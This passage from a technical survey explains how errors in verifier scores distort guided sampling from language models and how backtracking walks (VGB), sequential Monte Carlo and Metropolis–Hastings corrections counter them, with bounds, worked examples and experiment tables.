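In both bounds, n counts scoring decisions, so a program that scores blocks of 50 tokens makes only 20 decisions in a 1,000-token output. In *ETS*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse a method that scores blocks this way, using rollouts from a frozen generator instead of a trained verifier. If every score has the same additive error, their bound on the distance grows in proportion to the number of guidance steps. They warn that a single step at the end is not necessarily the best choice, because the error may differ in size from step to step. Longer blocks also have a larger coverage ratio, so the program needs more candidates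 for each block.

### Scores that lag one step behind

In a second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the scores contain the right information, but one digit too late to use. A generator writes zeros and ones by flipping a fair coin. The target distribution multiplies the probability of an output by e, about 2.72, for every 1 it contains, so each digit is a 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%. The verifier gives each prefix the true value of the prefix one digit shorter.

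The verifier ignores the digit being chosen, so both candidates get the same score. The program therefore picks each half the time, as the unguided generator does. At 100 digits, the distance from the target is already above 0.98, even though each score is within a factor of two of the true value. After the next digit, the score would show whether the previous choice was good, but stepwise guided sampling never goes back to use that information.

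Such delays can arise in training, since a finished sentence or line of code is often easier to judge than an incomplete one. Rohatgi and colleagues reproduced the effect with trained verifiers. Their outputs consist of blocks of, for example, five digits. The generator picks each of the first four digits at random, with equal chances of 0 and 1, then sets the fifth to 1 if the first four contain an odd number of ones and to 0 otherwise. An output earns a reward only if the fifth digit of every block is 0. The verifier can score the fifth digit just by reading it. The fifth digit is already determined once the fourth is chosen, but to score the fourth, the verifier has to work out whether the number of ones is odd, which is notoriously hard for neural networks to learn.

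The verifiers learned to score the fifth digits much sooner than the fourth. When a verifier has learned only the fifth digits, the program chooses every fourth digit without guidance and gets each block right half the time. One attempt in 256 therefore succeeds with eight blocks, and one in 1,024 with ten. Here the delay in learning the fourth digits causes the first kind of damage, because a wrong fourth digit makes the reward impossible to earn.

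### Why consistent scores do not drift

These failures have a common source, which becomes visible when one writes out the probability of a whole guided output. Let $s(x_{\le i})$ be the verifier's score for a prefix, and let $\bar s(x_{\le i})$ be the average score of its one-token continuations, weighted by the generator's probabilities. At each position the program multiplies the generator's probability by the new score and divides by the average $\bar s$ of the prefix before it. Multiplying over all positions and regrouping the factors gives

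$$Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,s(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\bar s(\varnothing)}\;\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{s(x_{\le i})}{\bar s(x_{\le i})},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty prefix. The first factor is the generator's distribution reweighted by the verifier's scores for finished outputs. If those final scores are correct, it is the target distribution. The product on the right contains all the damage from scores along the way.

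With exact values, every factor in that product is 1, because each value equals the average of the values one token later. In the letter example, the factor is about 1.05 (1.1/1.05) after an a and about 0.95 (1/1.05) after a b, so a string with many a's has many factors above 1.

Scores are consistent if $s(x_{\le i})=\bar s(x_{\le i})$ for every prefix. Consistent scores may still be wrong, but they are the exact values for a different reward, the verifier's own scores for finished outputs. The product disappears, and the program samples exactly from the generator's distribution reweighted by that other reward. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the target is then at most $\sqrt{2\ln\kappa}$, regardless of length. For errors of 10%, this bound is 0.44.

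The scores in the example become consistent if the verifier instead overrates a prefix by 10% whenever its *first* letter is an a, whatever the latest letter is. Over half of the prefixes have the same 10% error as before. The program chooses a as the first letter 52.4% of the time, but it chooses every later letter with the correct probabilities because both candidates carry the same error. The distance from the target is therefore 0.024 at any length.

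Ordinary training does not make scores consistent, since the verifier predicts each prefix's outcome separately. One of the verifiers that Mudgal and colleagues trained had consistency as its objective, but training meets such an objective only approximately. Consistency can also be built into the score. A developer trains a second language model with next-token probabilities $\tilde P$ and defines the score recursively:

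$$s(x_{\le i})=s(x_{<i})\,\frac{\tilde P(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{P(x_i\mid x_{<i})}.$$

The average of an implicit score over the next token, weighted by the generator's probabilities, always equals the previous score, because the probabilities $\tilde P$ sum to one. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier observation that implicit scores guide single tokens better than scores from a separately trained value model. They add that implicit scores may be harder to learn.

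The guarantee's condition is also hard to meet for long outputs. Guiding the generator with these scores amounts to sampling from the second model, and the score of a long prefix is a product of many probability ratios. If each ratio is off by 1% in the same direction, the score after 1,000 tokens is off by a factor of about 21,000. Consistency keeps guidance from amplifying this error, but the bound, which does not grow with length, still starts from a very large κ.

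### Why a low average error is not enough

All the bounds so far assume that the error is small for *every* prefix. Training can at best make it small on average, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small error under any of three natural averages or error measures does not guarantee good sampling. Each proof uses a secret string and verifier scores that look accurate but contain too little information about the string.

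The first measure is the relative error averaged over the generator's own outputs. For example, suppose each output has 40 digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. An output earns a reward only if its first 20 digits are all 0. That reward is about 1 if the last 20 digits match the secret string and about one in a million otherwise. The target distribution therefore gives half of the total probability to the single output that matches.

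The verifier scores the first 20 digits perfectly. After 20 zeros, it gives every prefix the same score of about one in a million, so its scores contain no information about the secret. The generator almost never writes 20 zeros followed by the start of the secret, so the average relative error is still below one in a million at every length. But any program that has only these scores must guess the last 20 digits, and for some secret it will write the right output less than once in a million attempts instead of half the time. Guidance makes prefixes with 20 leading zeros common, but they are so rare in unguided text that they barely affect an average error measured there.

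A verifier can have a small additive error on every prefix and still fail to guide the generator. Suppose the only rewarded output is a secret string of 40 binary digits. A correct prefix of 20 digits has a value of 1/2^20, since the generator must still guess the other 20. A verifier that scores every prefix of up to 20 digits as 0, and every longer one exactly, is never off by more than one in a million. But it gives no help with the first half, so the generator needs about a million guesses before it gets a score above zero. On hard tasks the values are tiny, so errors must be small relative to those values, not just relative to 1. The usual training loss, squared error on rewards of 0 or 1, measures additive error instead.

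Halving all the rewards halves every additive error but leaves the target distribution unchanged, so Rohatgi and colleagues measure additive errors relative to the generator's overall success rate. If every error is at most a small fraction of that rate, adding the same small amount to every score makes the verifier meet one of their conditions for good sampling. To do this, the developer must know the success rate, which is difficult to estimate on a hard problem.

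Squared error on log-values also fails, even when it is low on both the generator's outputs and the target's, though logarithms may seem to avoid the problem of scale by turning relative errors into differences. In another example with 40 digits, the generator starts with a 0 only once in 2.56 million outputs and flips a fair coin for every later digit. The target distribution starts with a 0 half the time, and after that 0 it almost always follows a secret string of 39 digits. The verifier is exact after a first 1, but after a first 0 it gives every prefix the score that would be correct for a prefix of the secret string.

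The verifier mis-scores only prefixes that begin with 0 and then depart from the secret. The generator rarely begins with 0, and the target rarely departs from the secret, so the root-mean-square error in the log-value is below 0.2 under both distributions. But the scores are the same for every secret, so a program that relies on them flips coins after a first 0 and almost never finds an output that should appear nearly half the time. Validating the verifier on unguided text and on perfect solutions would miss this flaw, because the errors affect prefixes that are rare in both and common only when the program follows the verifier's scores.

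### Bellman error and exponential lower bounds

The factors in the product formula suggest a different measure of quality. The Bellman error compares a prefix's score with the average score of its one-token continuations. It is at most ε if, for every prefix,

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\;\le\;\frac{s(x_{\le i})}{\bar s(x_{\le i})}\;\le\;1+\varepsilon.$$

The Bellman error is zero when the scores are consistent, and 5% in the example with the letters. A developer can check the error at a given prefix by scoring the possible next tokens, without any rollouts. A low Bellman error does not make the scores correct, since they might be consistent with the wrong reward. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) therefore assumes that the scores of finished outputs equal the true reward. If the Bellman error is also zero, every score equals the true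 value, as one can see by working backwards from the last token.

Under this assumption, Zhu and Lu prove that the output distribution of stepwise guided sampling over T steps is within a total variation distance of 2Tε from the target. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 over 1,000 steps therefore requires a Bellman error ε of at most 0.005%.

They also prove that a larger Bellman error can make every sampling method fail. In their construction, a generator chooses uniformly among L tokens at each of T steps. One secret path through the first two thirds of the steps leads to a high reward. During those steps, every prefix has a score of 1, so the scores can't be used to find the path. In the last third, the score is multiplied by L at each step if the prefix began with the secret path and divided by L otherwise. More than half of the target distribution lies on outputs that begin with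 the secret path.

A program that comes within a distance of 1/3 of the target must find this path more than a sixth of the time. There are $L^{2T/3}$ possible paths, and the program can't tell whether a path is the right one until it has written it out. It must therefore try at least a sixth of them. With two tokens ($L = 2$) and 30 steps ($T = 30$), that is about 175,000 paths.

To cover verifiers with a Bellman error of at most ε, Zhu and Lu replace L by 1 + ε and conclude that the work grows at least in proportion to

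$$(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}.$$

Taken literally, the proof then gives the generator 1 + ε tokens to choose from, which makes no sense for small ε. The result still holds if the generator instead chooses between two tokens about once every 0.7/ε steps and has only one option at the steps between, which gives the required number of paths. With a Bellman error of 10% and 300 steps, the bound is then roughly 30 million attempts. With a Bellman error of 1/300, the bound is only about 2, which is negligible.

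Zhu and Lu conclude that guaranteeing less than exponential work requires a Bellman error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The Bellman error compares a score only with the scores one step later, and such errors can compound by the end of the output. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a constant error, such as 10% at any length, can be good enough for a method that can backtrack. The two results are compatible because Rohatgi and colleagues measure the total error, by comparing a score with the true value.

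If the Bellman error is at most ε at each of T steps, the total error can be as large as a factor of $(1+\varepsilon)^T$. With ε = 1/T this factor is

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{T}\right)^{T}<e\approx 2.718,$$

however large T is. It is 2.705 for 100 steps and 2.717 for 1,000. Zhu and Lu's condition thus keeps the total error within a constant factor, as Rohatgi and colleagues require. The hard cases behind the lower bound violate that requirement badly. With a Bellman error of 10% and 300 steps, the verifier still gives the completed secret path a score of 1, while its true value is 1.1^100, or about 13,800.

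The reverse implication is much weaker. A total error within a factor κ limits the Bellman error only to a factor κ², which need not shrink as outputs get longer. In the example with the letters, the Bellman error stays at 5%. This could in principle compound to a factor of about 10^21 over 1,000 steps, but no score is ever more than 10% too high. The exponential lower bound does not apply here, and the scores still hold enough information to sample well. Stepwise guided sampling wastes that information because it commits to each letter as soon as it writes it.

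## Random backtracking and resampling as ways to limit error growth

To use that information, a program must be able to undo a choice, or hold several prefixes at once and drop the bad ones later. Botta and colleagues' program could erase only a fixed number of tokens at a time, and only a few times per output. Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB, instead erases tokens at random. The probabilities it uses make the verifier's errors on unfinished text cancel out.

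### A walk that can turn back

All possible prefixes form a tree. The empty prefix is the root, the one-token extensions of a prefix are its children, and the finished outputs are the leaves. Ordinary generation goes straight from the root to a leaf. VGB moves one token at a time in either direction. At a prefix $x_{\le i}$ with score $s(x_{\le i})$, each possible move has a weight:

- erasing the last token has weight $s(x_{\le i})$;
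- appending a token $v$ has weight $P(v\mid x_{\le i})\,s(x_{\le i},v)$.

The program rescales the weights to sum to one and draws a move. At the empty prefix it can only append, and at a finished output it can only erase. (In the version used for the proofs, it also stays put half the time, which ensures that the walk settles into a fixed distribution.) The program differs from stepwise guided sampling only in being able to erase, since the weights for appending are the same.

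In the earlier example with the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, a string earns a reward if it contains no *c*, and the verifier overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%. A prefix without a *c* has a true value of about 0.2 with four letters left to write and 0.3 with three left. If the prefix with four letters left ends in *a*, its score is 0.22. Erasing then has weight 0.22, appending *a* has weight 1/3 · 0.33 = 0.11, appending *b* has weight 0.10, and appending *c* has weight 0. The program therefore erases with probability 51%, appends *a* with probability 26% and appends *b* with probability 23%. If the prefix ends in *b*, erasing has weight 0.20 and probability 49%. The program still appends *a* slightly too often, but it is also slightly more likely to erase an *a* than a *b*.

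The two effects cancel exactly. To see this, multiply all the weights at a prefix by the generator's probability of that prefix. Appending $v$ then has weight $P(x_{\le i},v)\,s(x_{\le i},v)$, and erasing $v$ again from the longer prefix has the same weight. When every move weighs the same in both directions, a random walk spends its time at each point in proportion to the total weight of the moves there. A finished output has only one move, so its share of the time is proportional to

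$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,s(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

If the scores of finished outputs are the exact rewards, this is the target distribution. It does not depend on the scores of unfinished prefixes, which affect only how quickly the walk moves around the tree and how long it spends at those prefixes. But if the verifier also scores the finished outputs, its mistakes on them remain in the resulting distribution.

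The idea comes from theoretical computer science. Sinclair and Jerrum introduced a walk of this kind in 1989 to draw random solutions to a problem, using only rough counts of how many full solutions extend each partial solution. If the generator flips fair coins, the value of a prefix is the share of its completions that are solutions, so a rough count is equivalent to an imperfect value. Rohatgi and colleagues extend the walk to any generator and to graded rewards.

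### What the walk guarantees and how long it takes

Suppose every score is within a factor κ of the true value and the final rewards are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that $n^2\kappa^4$ moves, up to constants and logarithms, then bring the distribution of finished outputs close to the target. Each further halving of the distance takes about that many more moves. The verifier's errors therefore slow the walk but do not limit its accuracy. If the scores can be off by a factor of two, the bound on the number of moves is 16 times as large as with exact scores.

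The factor $n^2$ arises because the prefix is as likely to shrink as to grow. When the values are exact, each value is the average of the values one token later, so the weights for appending a token add up to the weight for erasing one. The prefix length therefore behaves like a count that rises or falls by one on each coin flip. Such a count first reaches $n$ after $n^2$ flips on average, so an output of 1,000 tokens takes about a million moves.

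Even after that, the walk is at a finished output on only about one move in $2n$. A program that stops after a fixed number of moves will usually stop at an unfinished prefix and have to start again, which raises the total to about $n^3$. Making the walk stay longer at finished outputs brings the total back to $n^2$. Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that methods of this type cannot do much better.

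A bound on every score also rules out a score of zero for a prefix that could still succeed. The walk would never enter such a prefix, and everything beyond it would be lost. Since training can at best make errors small on average, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a second theorem with a weaker assumption. Over prefixes drawn from the target distribution, the ratio of score to value and the ratio of value to score must both average at most κ. This theorem does not need exact final rewards, but it allows about $n^5$ moves and promises less. For all but a fraction δ of the target distribution, VGB writes an output at most

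$$\frac{48\,n\,\kappa^2}{\delta}$$

times less often than it should. With 100 tokens, κ = 1.1 and δ = 0.1, that factor is about 58,000. The important point is that it grows only in proportion to the length, while the corresponding factor for stepwise guided sampling can grow exponentially. Someone who can check finished outputs exactly and needs only one good one can then draw many outputs from VGB and keep the best.

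### Experiments with VGB

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first finished output instead of after a fixed number of moves. This saves time, but the guarantee no longer applies, because outputs that are easy to reach may come first too often. In the three-letter example, the calculated distribution of the first finished string stays within a total variation distance of 0.02 from the target at any length, whereas stepwise guided sampling reaches 0.55 at 1,000 letters. A biased choice early in the string does little harm, because the walk will probably erase and remake it many times before it finishes.

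The experiment with trained verifiers gave similar results. For strings of 5 to 10 letters, VGB's outputs were closer to the target than those of stepwise guided sampling, and its advantage grew with length. The number of moves rose roughly with the square of the length when the verifier had plenty of training data, and faster when it had little.

VGB also helped in the parity task, where verifiers learned to score the last digit of each block before the earlier digits. After a wrong fourth digit in a block of five, any fifth digit the generator writes scores near zero, so the walk almost always steps back. Once the verifiers had learned to score the last digits, VGB found rewarded outputs faster than stepwise guided sampling with restarts, and the gap widened as the number of blocks grew. The theorems do not cover this case, because a prefix with a wrong fourth digit has a positive score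 but a value of zero.

For the bracket task, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small transformer mainly on square brackets and then gave it a difficult prefix of 16 round brackets. The table shows results for 3,000 completions per method. In each step, either the generator writes one token or the walk erases one.

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
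| Stepwise guided sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 candidates for each token | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Always keeping the highest-scoring candidate gave accurate but monotonous output. With 32 candidates, all the correct completions were the same string. VGB was almost as accurate as the best of these methods. Its output was as varied as that of stepwise guided sampling, but it took 23 times as many steps. Even with exact scores it would have needed 17² = 289 steps, so most of the steps are due to the method and not to the verifier's errors. Adding momentum, an older technique for speeding up such walks, makes the walk less likely to reverse direction.

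If a parser can check the finished strings, a program could repeat stepwise guided sampling until one passes, which takes only about 17/0.58 ≈ 29 steps per correct string. VGB is then worth the extra computation only if it matters how often each output appears. Rohatgi and colleagues tested this on 12 difficult beginnings, with exact rewards for finished strings, by comparing where the opening brackets fell with where they fall under the target distribution. VGB had a lower error on all 12, averaging 0.25 against 0.39 for stepwise guided sampling, but momentum removed most of this advantage.

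Running the generator alone until a string passes the parser also gives the right proportions, without any verifier. This took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB. For an output of length $n$, the average number of steps is $n$ divided by the success rate for repeated attempts, and at least about $n^2$ for VGB. VGB therefore takes fewer steps only when the generator's success rate is below $1/n$, which is about 6% for 17 symbols and 0.1% for 1,000 tokens.

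Results with pretrained language models were more modest. Using Qwen2.5-0.5B, Rohatgi and colleagues generated Python tests for the list function from Botta and colleagues' experiment. They compared the list lengths in 1,000 correct tests with those under the target distribution. The error was 69.8 (standard error 8.0) for VGB and 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for stepwise guided sampling, so the difference is a little over twice its own standard error. The types of object in the lists and the share of distinct tests were about the same for both methods.

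The verifier for these tests averaged the generator's hidden states over the whole output so far. When it used only the last token's hidden state, VGB was no longer more accurate than stepwise guided sampling. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this state may mostly reflect the most recent tokens. If it doesn't reflect an early mistake, the verifier's scores can't guide VGB back to correct it.

The last experiment used no trained verifier. The task was to generate a 32-token story without the letter "e", and Qwen2.5-0.5B succeeded in only 6 of 10,000 unguided attempts. The score was α^m for a prefix with no "e" and m tokens still to write, and 0 for any other prefix. With this score, stepwise guided sampling just blocks forbidden tokens, regardless of α, and the model wrote about "hamburgars". In VGB, the probability of erasing is α/(α + q), where q is the generator's total probability for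 allowed next tokens. With α = 0.3, VGB erases 30% of the time if q is 0.7, but 94% of the time if q is 0.02. It therefore tends to abandon a word that needs an "e" instead of misspelling it. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's stories more coherent over a wide range of α, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probabilities.

### Many prefixes in parallel

A walk of a million moves is slow partly because each move must wait for the one before. Sequential Monte Carlo, a standard method in statistics, spreads the work over many prefixes that the hardware can extend at the same time. With N prefixes, each round has three parts:

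1. The generator extends every prefix by one token or block.
2. The program gives each prefix a weight, which is its new score divided by its score before the extension.
3. The program draws N prefixes from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights.

Suppose four prefixes all have a score of 0.4 and extending them changes the scores to 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The weights are 2, 1, 1 and 0. On average, the next round starts with two copies of the first prefix, one each of the second and third, and none of the fourth. Unlike beam search, the method sometimes keeps a low-scoring prefix and drops a high-scoring one.

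Each weight is the ratio of the new score to the old one because earlier rounds have already applied the old score. The product of the weights along a finished output is the final reward divided by the score of the empty prefix, as in the sampling identity. With enough prefixes, errors in the intermediate scores therefore cancel, as they do in VGB.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, calculate how many prefixes are enough. Their measure of the verifier's error is the chi-squared divergence D. For prefixes of a given length, it satisfies

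$$1+D=\mathbb{E}_{P^*}\!\left[\frac{s}{V}\right]\cdot\mathbb{E}_{P^*}\!\left[\frac{V}{s}\right],$$

where $P^*$ is the target distribution. D is zero if every score is the same multiple of the true value. It is 1 if, for example, the verifier overrates half of the prefixes by a factor of 2.4 and underrates the other half by the same factor. If the final rewards are exact and D is the largest divergence at any length, the total variation distance from the target is at most

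$$n\,\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}\,(D+1)}{N}}.$$

For an output of 10 blocks with a coverage ratio per step of 2 and a divergence of 1, the bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 with N = 10² · 2 · 2 / 0.1² = 40,000 prefixes, though fewer may be enough. The experiments by Golowich and colleagues used between 2 and 128 prefixes. For 32 prefixes, the formula gives a bound of 3.5, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1.

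The theorem still has two advantages over the second guarantee for VGB. Both cover an average error, but the theorem guarantees closeness to the target, while VGB's guarantee only limits how rare an output can become. The program also needs only $n$ rounds, regardless of how many prefixes it uses. But the theorem requires exact final rewards, which VGB's second guarantee does not.

A single good prefix with a score of zero makes D infinite. Golowich and colleagues therefore prove another version of the bound, in which severely underrated prefixes add their share of the target distribution to the distance. If the verifier gives near-zero scores to prefixes that make up 0.5% of the target distribution in each of the first nine rounds, they add at most 4.5 percentage points to the distance.

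### Why exact scores are not enough

Stepwise guided sampling with exact scores needs only one prefix to sample from the target distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo with one prefix makes no use of the verifier, because each draw has only one candidate. In the task where only a string of twenty zeros is acceptable, two prefixes succeed only 0.3% of the time, because both coin flips come out wrong in a quarter of the rounds. Eight prefixes succeed 92% of the time. For other tasks, Golowich and colleagues prove that the number of prefixes must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ to get close to the target distribution, even with exact scores and a coverage ratio per step of 2.

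The trouble is that each prefix's chance of survival depends on which other prefixes happen to be in the same round. Golowich and colleagues remove this dependence with a rejection step. The program picks one of the current prefixes at random, has the generator extend it, and keeps the result with probability

$$\frac{s(x_{\le i})}{\eta\,s(x_{<i})},$$

where η is at least as large as the largest factor by which a score can rise in one step. It repeats this until it has N new prefixes. With N = 1, this is stepwise guided sampling again. The table shows how many prefixes are enough for a distance of 0.1 in the example with 10 blocks, according to the two bounds.

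| Divergence D | Ordinary version | With the rejection step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 8,100 |
| 0.01 | 20,200 | 81 |
| 0 | 20,000 | 1 |

A better verifier therefore at most halves the requirement for the ordinary version but nearly eliminates it for the version with rejection. The rejection step requires extra generator calls, about η for each prefix the program keeps if the scores are accurate. The developer also has to know a suitable η in advance.

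Another modification helps when every score is within a fixed factor of the true value. The product of the average weights from all the rounds estimates the generator's success rate, and runs with a low estimate contribute too much to the final mixture of outputs. The program corrects this by accepting a run's result with probability proportional to its estimate and otherwise starting again. The required number of prefixes then grows only in proportion to $n$ and, like the running time of VGB, only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

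No method of this kind can manage with a fixed number of prefixes at every length. Golowich and colleagues prove this for all methods without lookahead, meaning those that choose which prefixes to keep without seeing any later scores. Even if all scores are within a factor of about 20 of the true values and the coverage ratio per step is 2, the number of prefixes must exceed

$$\frac{\log n}{4\log\log n}$$

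for very long outputs. This is a statement of principle. At 1,000 steps the expression is still below 1, so it rules out nothing at practical lengths. The gap between this lower bound and the thousands of prefixes in the upper bounds is enormous, and nobody has closed it.

### Sampling accuracy and correct answers

Golowich and colleagues tested whether their two quantities, coverage and verifier error, predict sampling error in real language models. They first built a task in which the exact value of each prefix is known. The generator was Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt and the target was the same model with another, so a prefix's value is the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts. With 32 prefixes, the sampling error was larger when the target was further from the generator. In a separate test, it was also larger when the scores were less accurate, as the theory predicts.

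In mathematics, by contrast, sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the great majority of problems in MATH-500, a standard set of 500. Golowich and colleagues ran each method 100 times on every problem, with a small Qwen2.5 model generating solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the verifier. Sequential Monte Carlo used 32 prefixes and returned the finished solution with the highest score. Results on the harder AIME competitions were similar. Earlier comparisons had reported only averages, which could have hidden many problems on which resampling reduced accuracy.

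Golowich and colleagues then made the verifier's scores more or less extreme on ten of the problems and estimated the divergence from the target distribution for each setting. Larger divergence often went with higher accuracy. The test returned a surviving solution at random, so accuracy did not depend on choosing well among the survivors. They suspect that extreme scores remove wrong prefixes more thoroughly but also remove some correct approaches, which increases the divergence but does no harm to someone who needs only one correct answer. Ten problems is a small sample, but the explanation is plausible, and it means that a developer should not choose a verifier for mathematics by its divergence alone.

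### Correcting whole outputs

Zhu and Lu correct stepwise guided sampling by choosing between complete outputs, rather than by erasing single tokens or resampling prefixes. Their program generates a complete output by stepwise guided sampling, then repeatedly generates another and decides whether to replace the current one with it. It decides using the Metropolis–Hastings test, a general method for turning samples from a distorted distribution into samples from the right one.

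The test uses the product formula for guided sampling, in which each inner prefix contributes a distortion of $s(x_{\le i})/\bar s(x_{\le i})$, its score divided by the average score one token later. The program computes the inverse of the total distortion for each output,

$$c(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\bar s(x_{\le i})}{s(x_{\le i})},$$

and replaces the current output with the new one with probability $\min(1,\,c_{\text{new}}/c_{\text{current}})$. In the three-letter example, suppose the new string has ten more a's than the current one and both end in the same letter. The program then accepts it with probability 1/1.1^10, or 39%, which offsets the verifier's preference for a.

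When the steps are whole sentences, the program cannot compute the averages exactly. Instead, it samples a pool of candidates at each step, uses their average score, and picks the next step from the same pool. Zhu and Lu show that the test remains exact if the calculation includes the random choice of the pool. For an output of T steps, their theorem uses pools of roughly T² candidates, so the total work grows with T³. Ten steps require about 100 candidates per step, but a thousand steps require about a million per step, so the method suits long blocks rather than single tokens.

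The advantage is that reducing the distance from 0.1 to 0.001 takes only about three times as many comparisons, whereas Zhu and Lu's bound for sequential Monte Carlo requires 100 times as many prefixes. Both results assume a Bellman error of about 1/T or less. When the error is larger, as in the letter example, the program may keep one string for a very long time. At 10,000 letters, the numbers of a's in two guided strings typically differ by about 70, so the acceptance probability can be as low as one in 800.

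Their theorems also assume that no score changes by more than a fixed factor in one step. This excludes a verifier that gives a hopeless prefix a score of zero, although that is the most useful thing a verifier can do in the task with twenty zeros. The corresponding theorems for VGB and for ordinary sequential Monte Carlo do not need this assumption.

### Optimal rewinding and text without a fixed order

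If the only goal is to reach a correct output quickly, backtracking far may be unnecessary. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) study programs that can return to any earlier prefix at any time, and prove which of them reaches a given target in the fewest steps on average. The best program keeps one prefix and has the generator extend it. If the extension is closer to the target, the program keeps it permanently. Otherwise it discards the extension and tries again, so it never undoes more than the latest step.

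"Closer" here refers to the expected number of steps the best program still needs, not to the value. A verifier would have to predict this number, and the proof assumes it does so exactly. Azarmehr and colleagues show that even predictions within a small percentage of the truth can be too inaccurate if an adversary chooses the errors. If each query returns the right number plus fresh random noise, a modified program still works well because it can average several answers. A trained verifier normally returns the same score every time, so averaging would not remove its errors.

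A more robust variant solved 81% of puzzles in the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to get 24. Tree of Thoughts, an earlier search method, solved 74%. The variant used about 15,300 tokens per puzzle, compared with 19,200 for Tree of Thoughts. The 81% is the better of two runs, so the true gap in accuracy may be smaller.

VGB can erase only the latest token, so repairing an early mistake means deleting everything after it. Jeon, Vuong and Tao (2026), in *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model*, remove this limit for diffusion models, which can fill in blanks in any order. Their walk can fill any blank position or blank out any filled one. The weight of a move is again the same in both directions, so errors in the scores of partly filled outputs cancel as before, provided that the final rewards are exact. A direct translation of VGB would be exponentially slow, so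 Jeon and colleagues add a correction that balances the number of ways to fill and to blank. If each move changes one position, the number of moves then grows with the square of the output's length.

This walk can also start from a finished but faulty output and repair it. In a bracket-editing task, it reached near-perfect accuracy with far fewer moves than the left-to-right version. It is more likely to blank a position if the rest of the output scores high, so it tends to find the faulty symbol directly. Jeon and colleagues also report gains on Sudoku and molecule design.

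Golowich and colleagues prove that their bounds on sequential Monte Carlo hold for any process that moves through a fixed number of states, including continuous ones. The bounds should therefore also apply to diffusion models that turn random noise into an image step by step, but the experiments cover only language models.

### Where exact final rewards come from

Almost all of these guarantees assume that the program can score a finished output without error. A parser can do this for brackets, a proof checker for formal proofs, and a simple rule for Sudoku. Tests can do it for code only if they cover everything the code is supposed to do. Ordinary mathematics usually has no such check at the time of use, since the correct answer is what the user wants to know. In the MATH-500 experiment, the same imperfect verifier scored both the unfinished and the finished solutions.

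Without exact final rewards, VGB and sequential Monte Carlo can still keep errors from building up, but with more computation their output distributions approach the generator's distribution reweighted by the verifier's scores for finished outputs. If the verifier scores a wrong solution as highly as a correct one, this reweighting does not make the wrong solution less likely relative to the correct one, and a longer walk or more prefixes will not fix that.

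## Why more samples cannot make up for wrong acceptances

When no exact check exists, a program has to use an imperfect verifier to choose among finished outputs. Generating more outputs raises the chance that at least one is correct, but it also gives the verifier more chances to accept a wrong one.

### The success formula and its ceiling

Suppose the generator independently writes $N$ finished outputs for one task, each correct with probability $p$. The verifier accepts a correct output with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. The program returns one of the accepted outputs at random, or nothing if the verifier accepts none, which counts as a failure. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the exact probability that this program returns a correct output.

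A single output is both correct and accepted with probability $\tau p$. It is accepted, correct or not, with probability $s=\tau p+f(1-p)$. The share of correct outputs among the accepted ones is therefore $\tau p/s$. A random pick among the accepted outputs is correct with this same probability, however many there are. The verifier accepts at least one output with probability $1-(1-s)^N$, so the probability of success is

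$$S_N=\frac{\tau p}{s}\,\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big).$$

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the success rate approaches $\tau p/s$, the precision ceiling. More samples only reduce the chance that the program returns nothing. The table shows the effect for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones.

| Samples | Generator right 30% of the time: a correct output exists | The program returns one | Generator right 5% of the time: a correct output exists | The program returns one |
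|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% | 19% | 15% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 79% | 56% | 29% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 79% | 96% | 32% |

The ceiling on the success rate is 79% for the stronger generator and 32% for the weaker one. With the weaker generator, at least one of 16 samples is correct 56% of the time, but the program returns a correct one only 29% of the time. Going from 16 to 64 samples makes it far more likely that at least one is correct, but raises the success rate by only three points.

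The ceiling is easier to read as odds. For an accepted output, the odds of being correct are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\tau}{f}.$$

If the verifier accepted every correct output, the weaker generator's ceiling would rise only from 32% to 34%. Halving the false acceptances would raise it to 49%. To reach 90%, the verifier could accept only about one wrong output in 190. (Applied to a single step, the same ratio gives the 990 in 991 from the earlier example of errors that build up within one output.)

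*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent result in terms of the difference $\tau-f$. Filtering raises the success rate $p$ by $p(1-p)(\tau-f)/s$, so a verifier that accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate does not improve it.

Under this selection rule, the second accepted output is no more likely to be correct than the first, so the program can stop as soon as the verifier accepts one. In Iyengar's simulations, which were based on measured acceptance rates for programming contests, stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the budget at about the same success rate.

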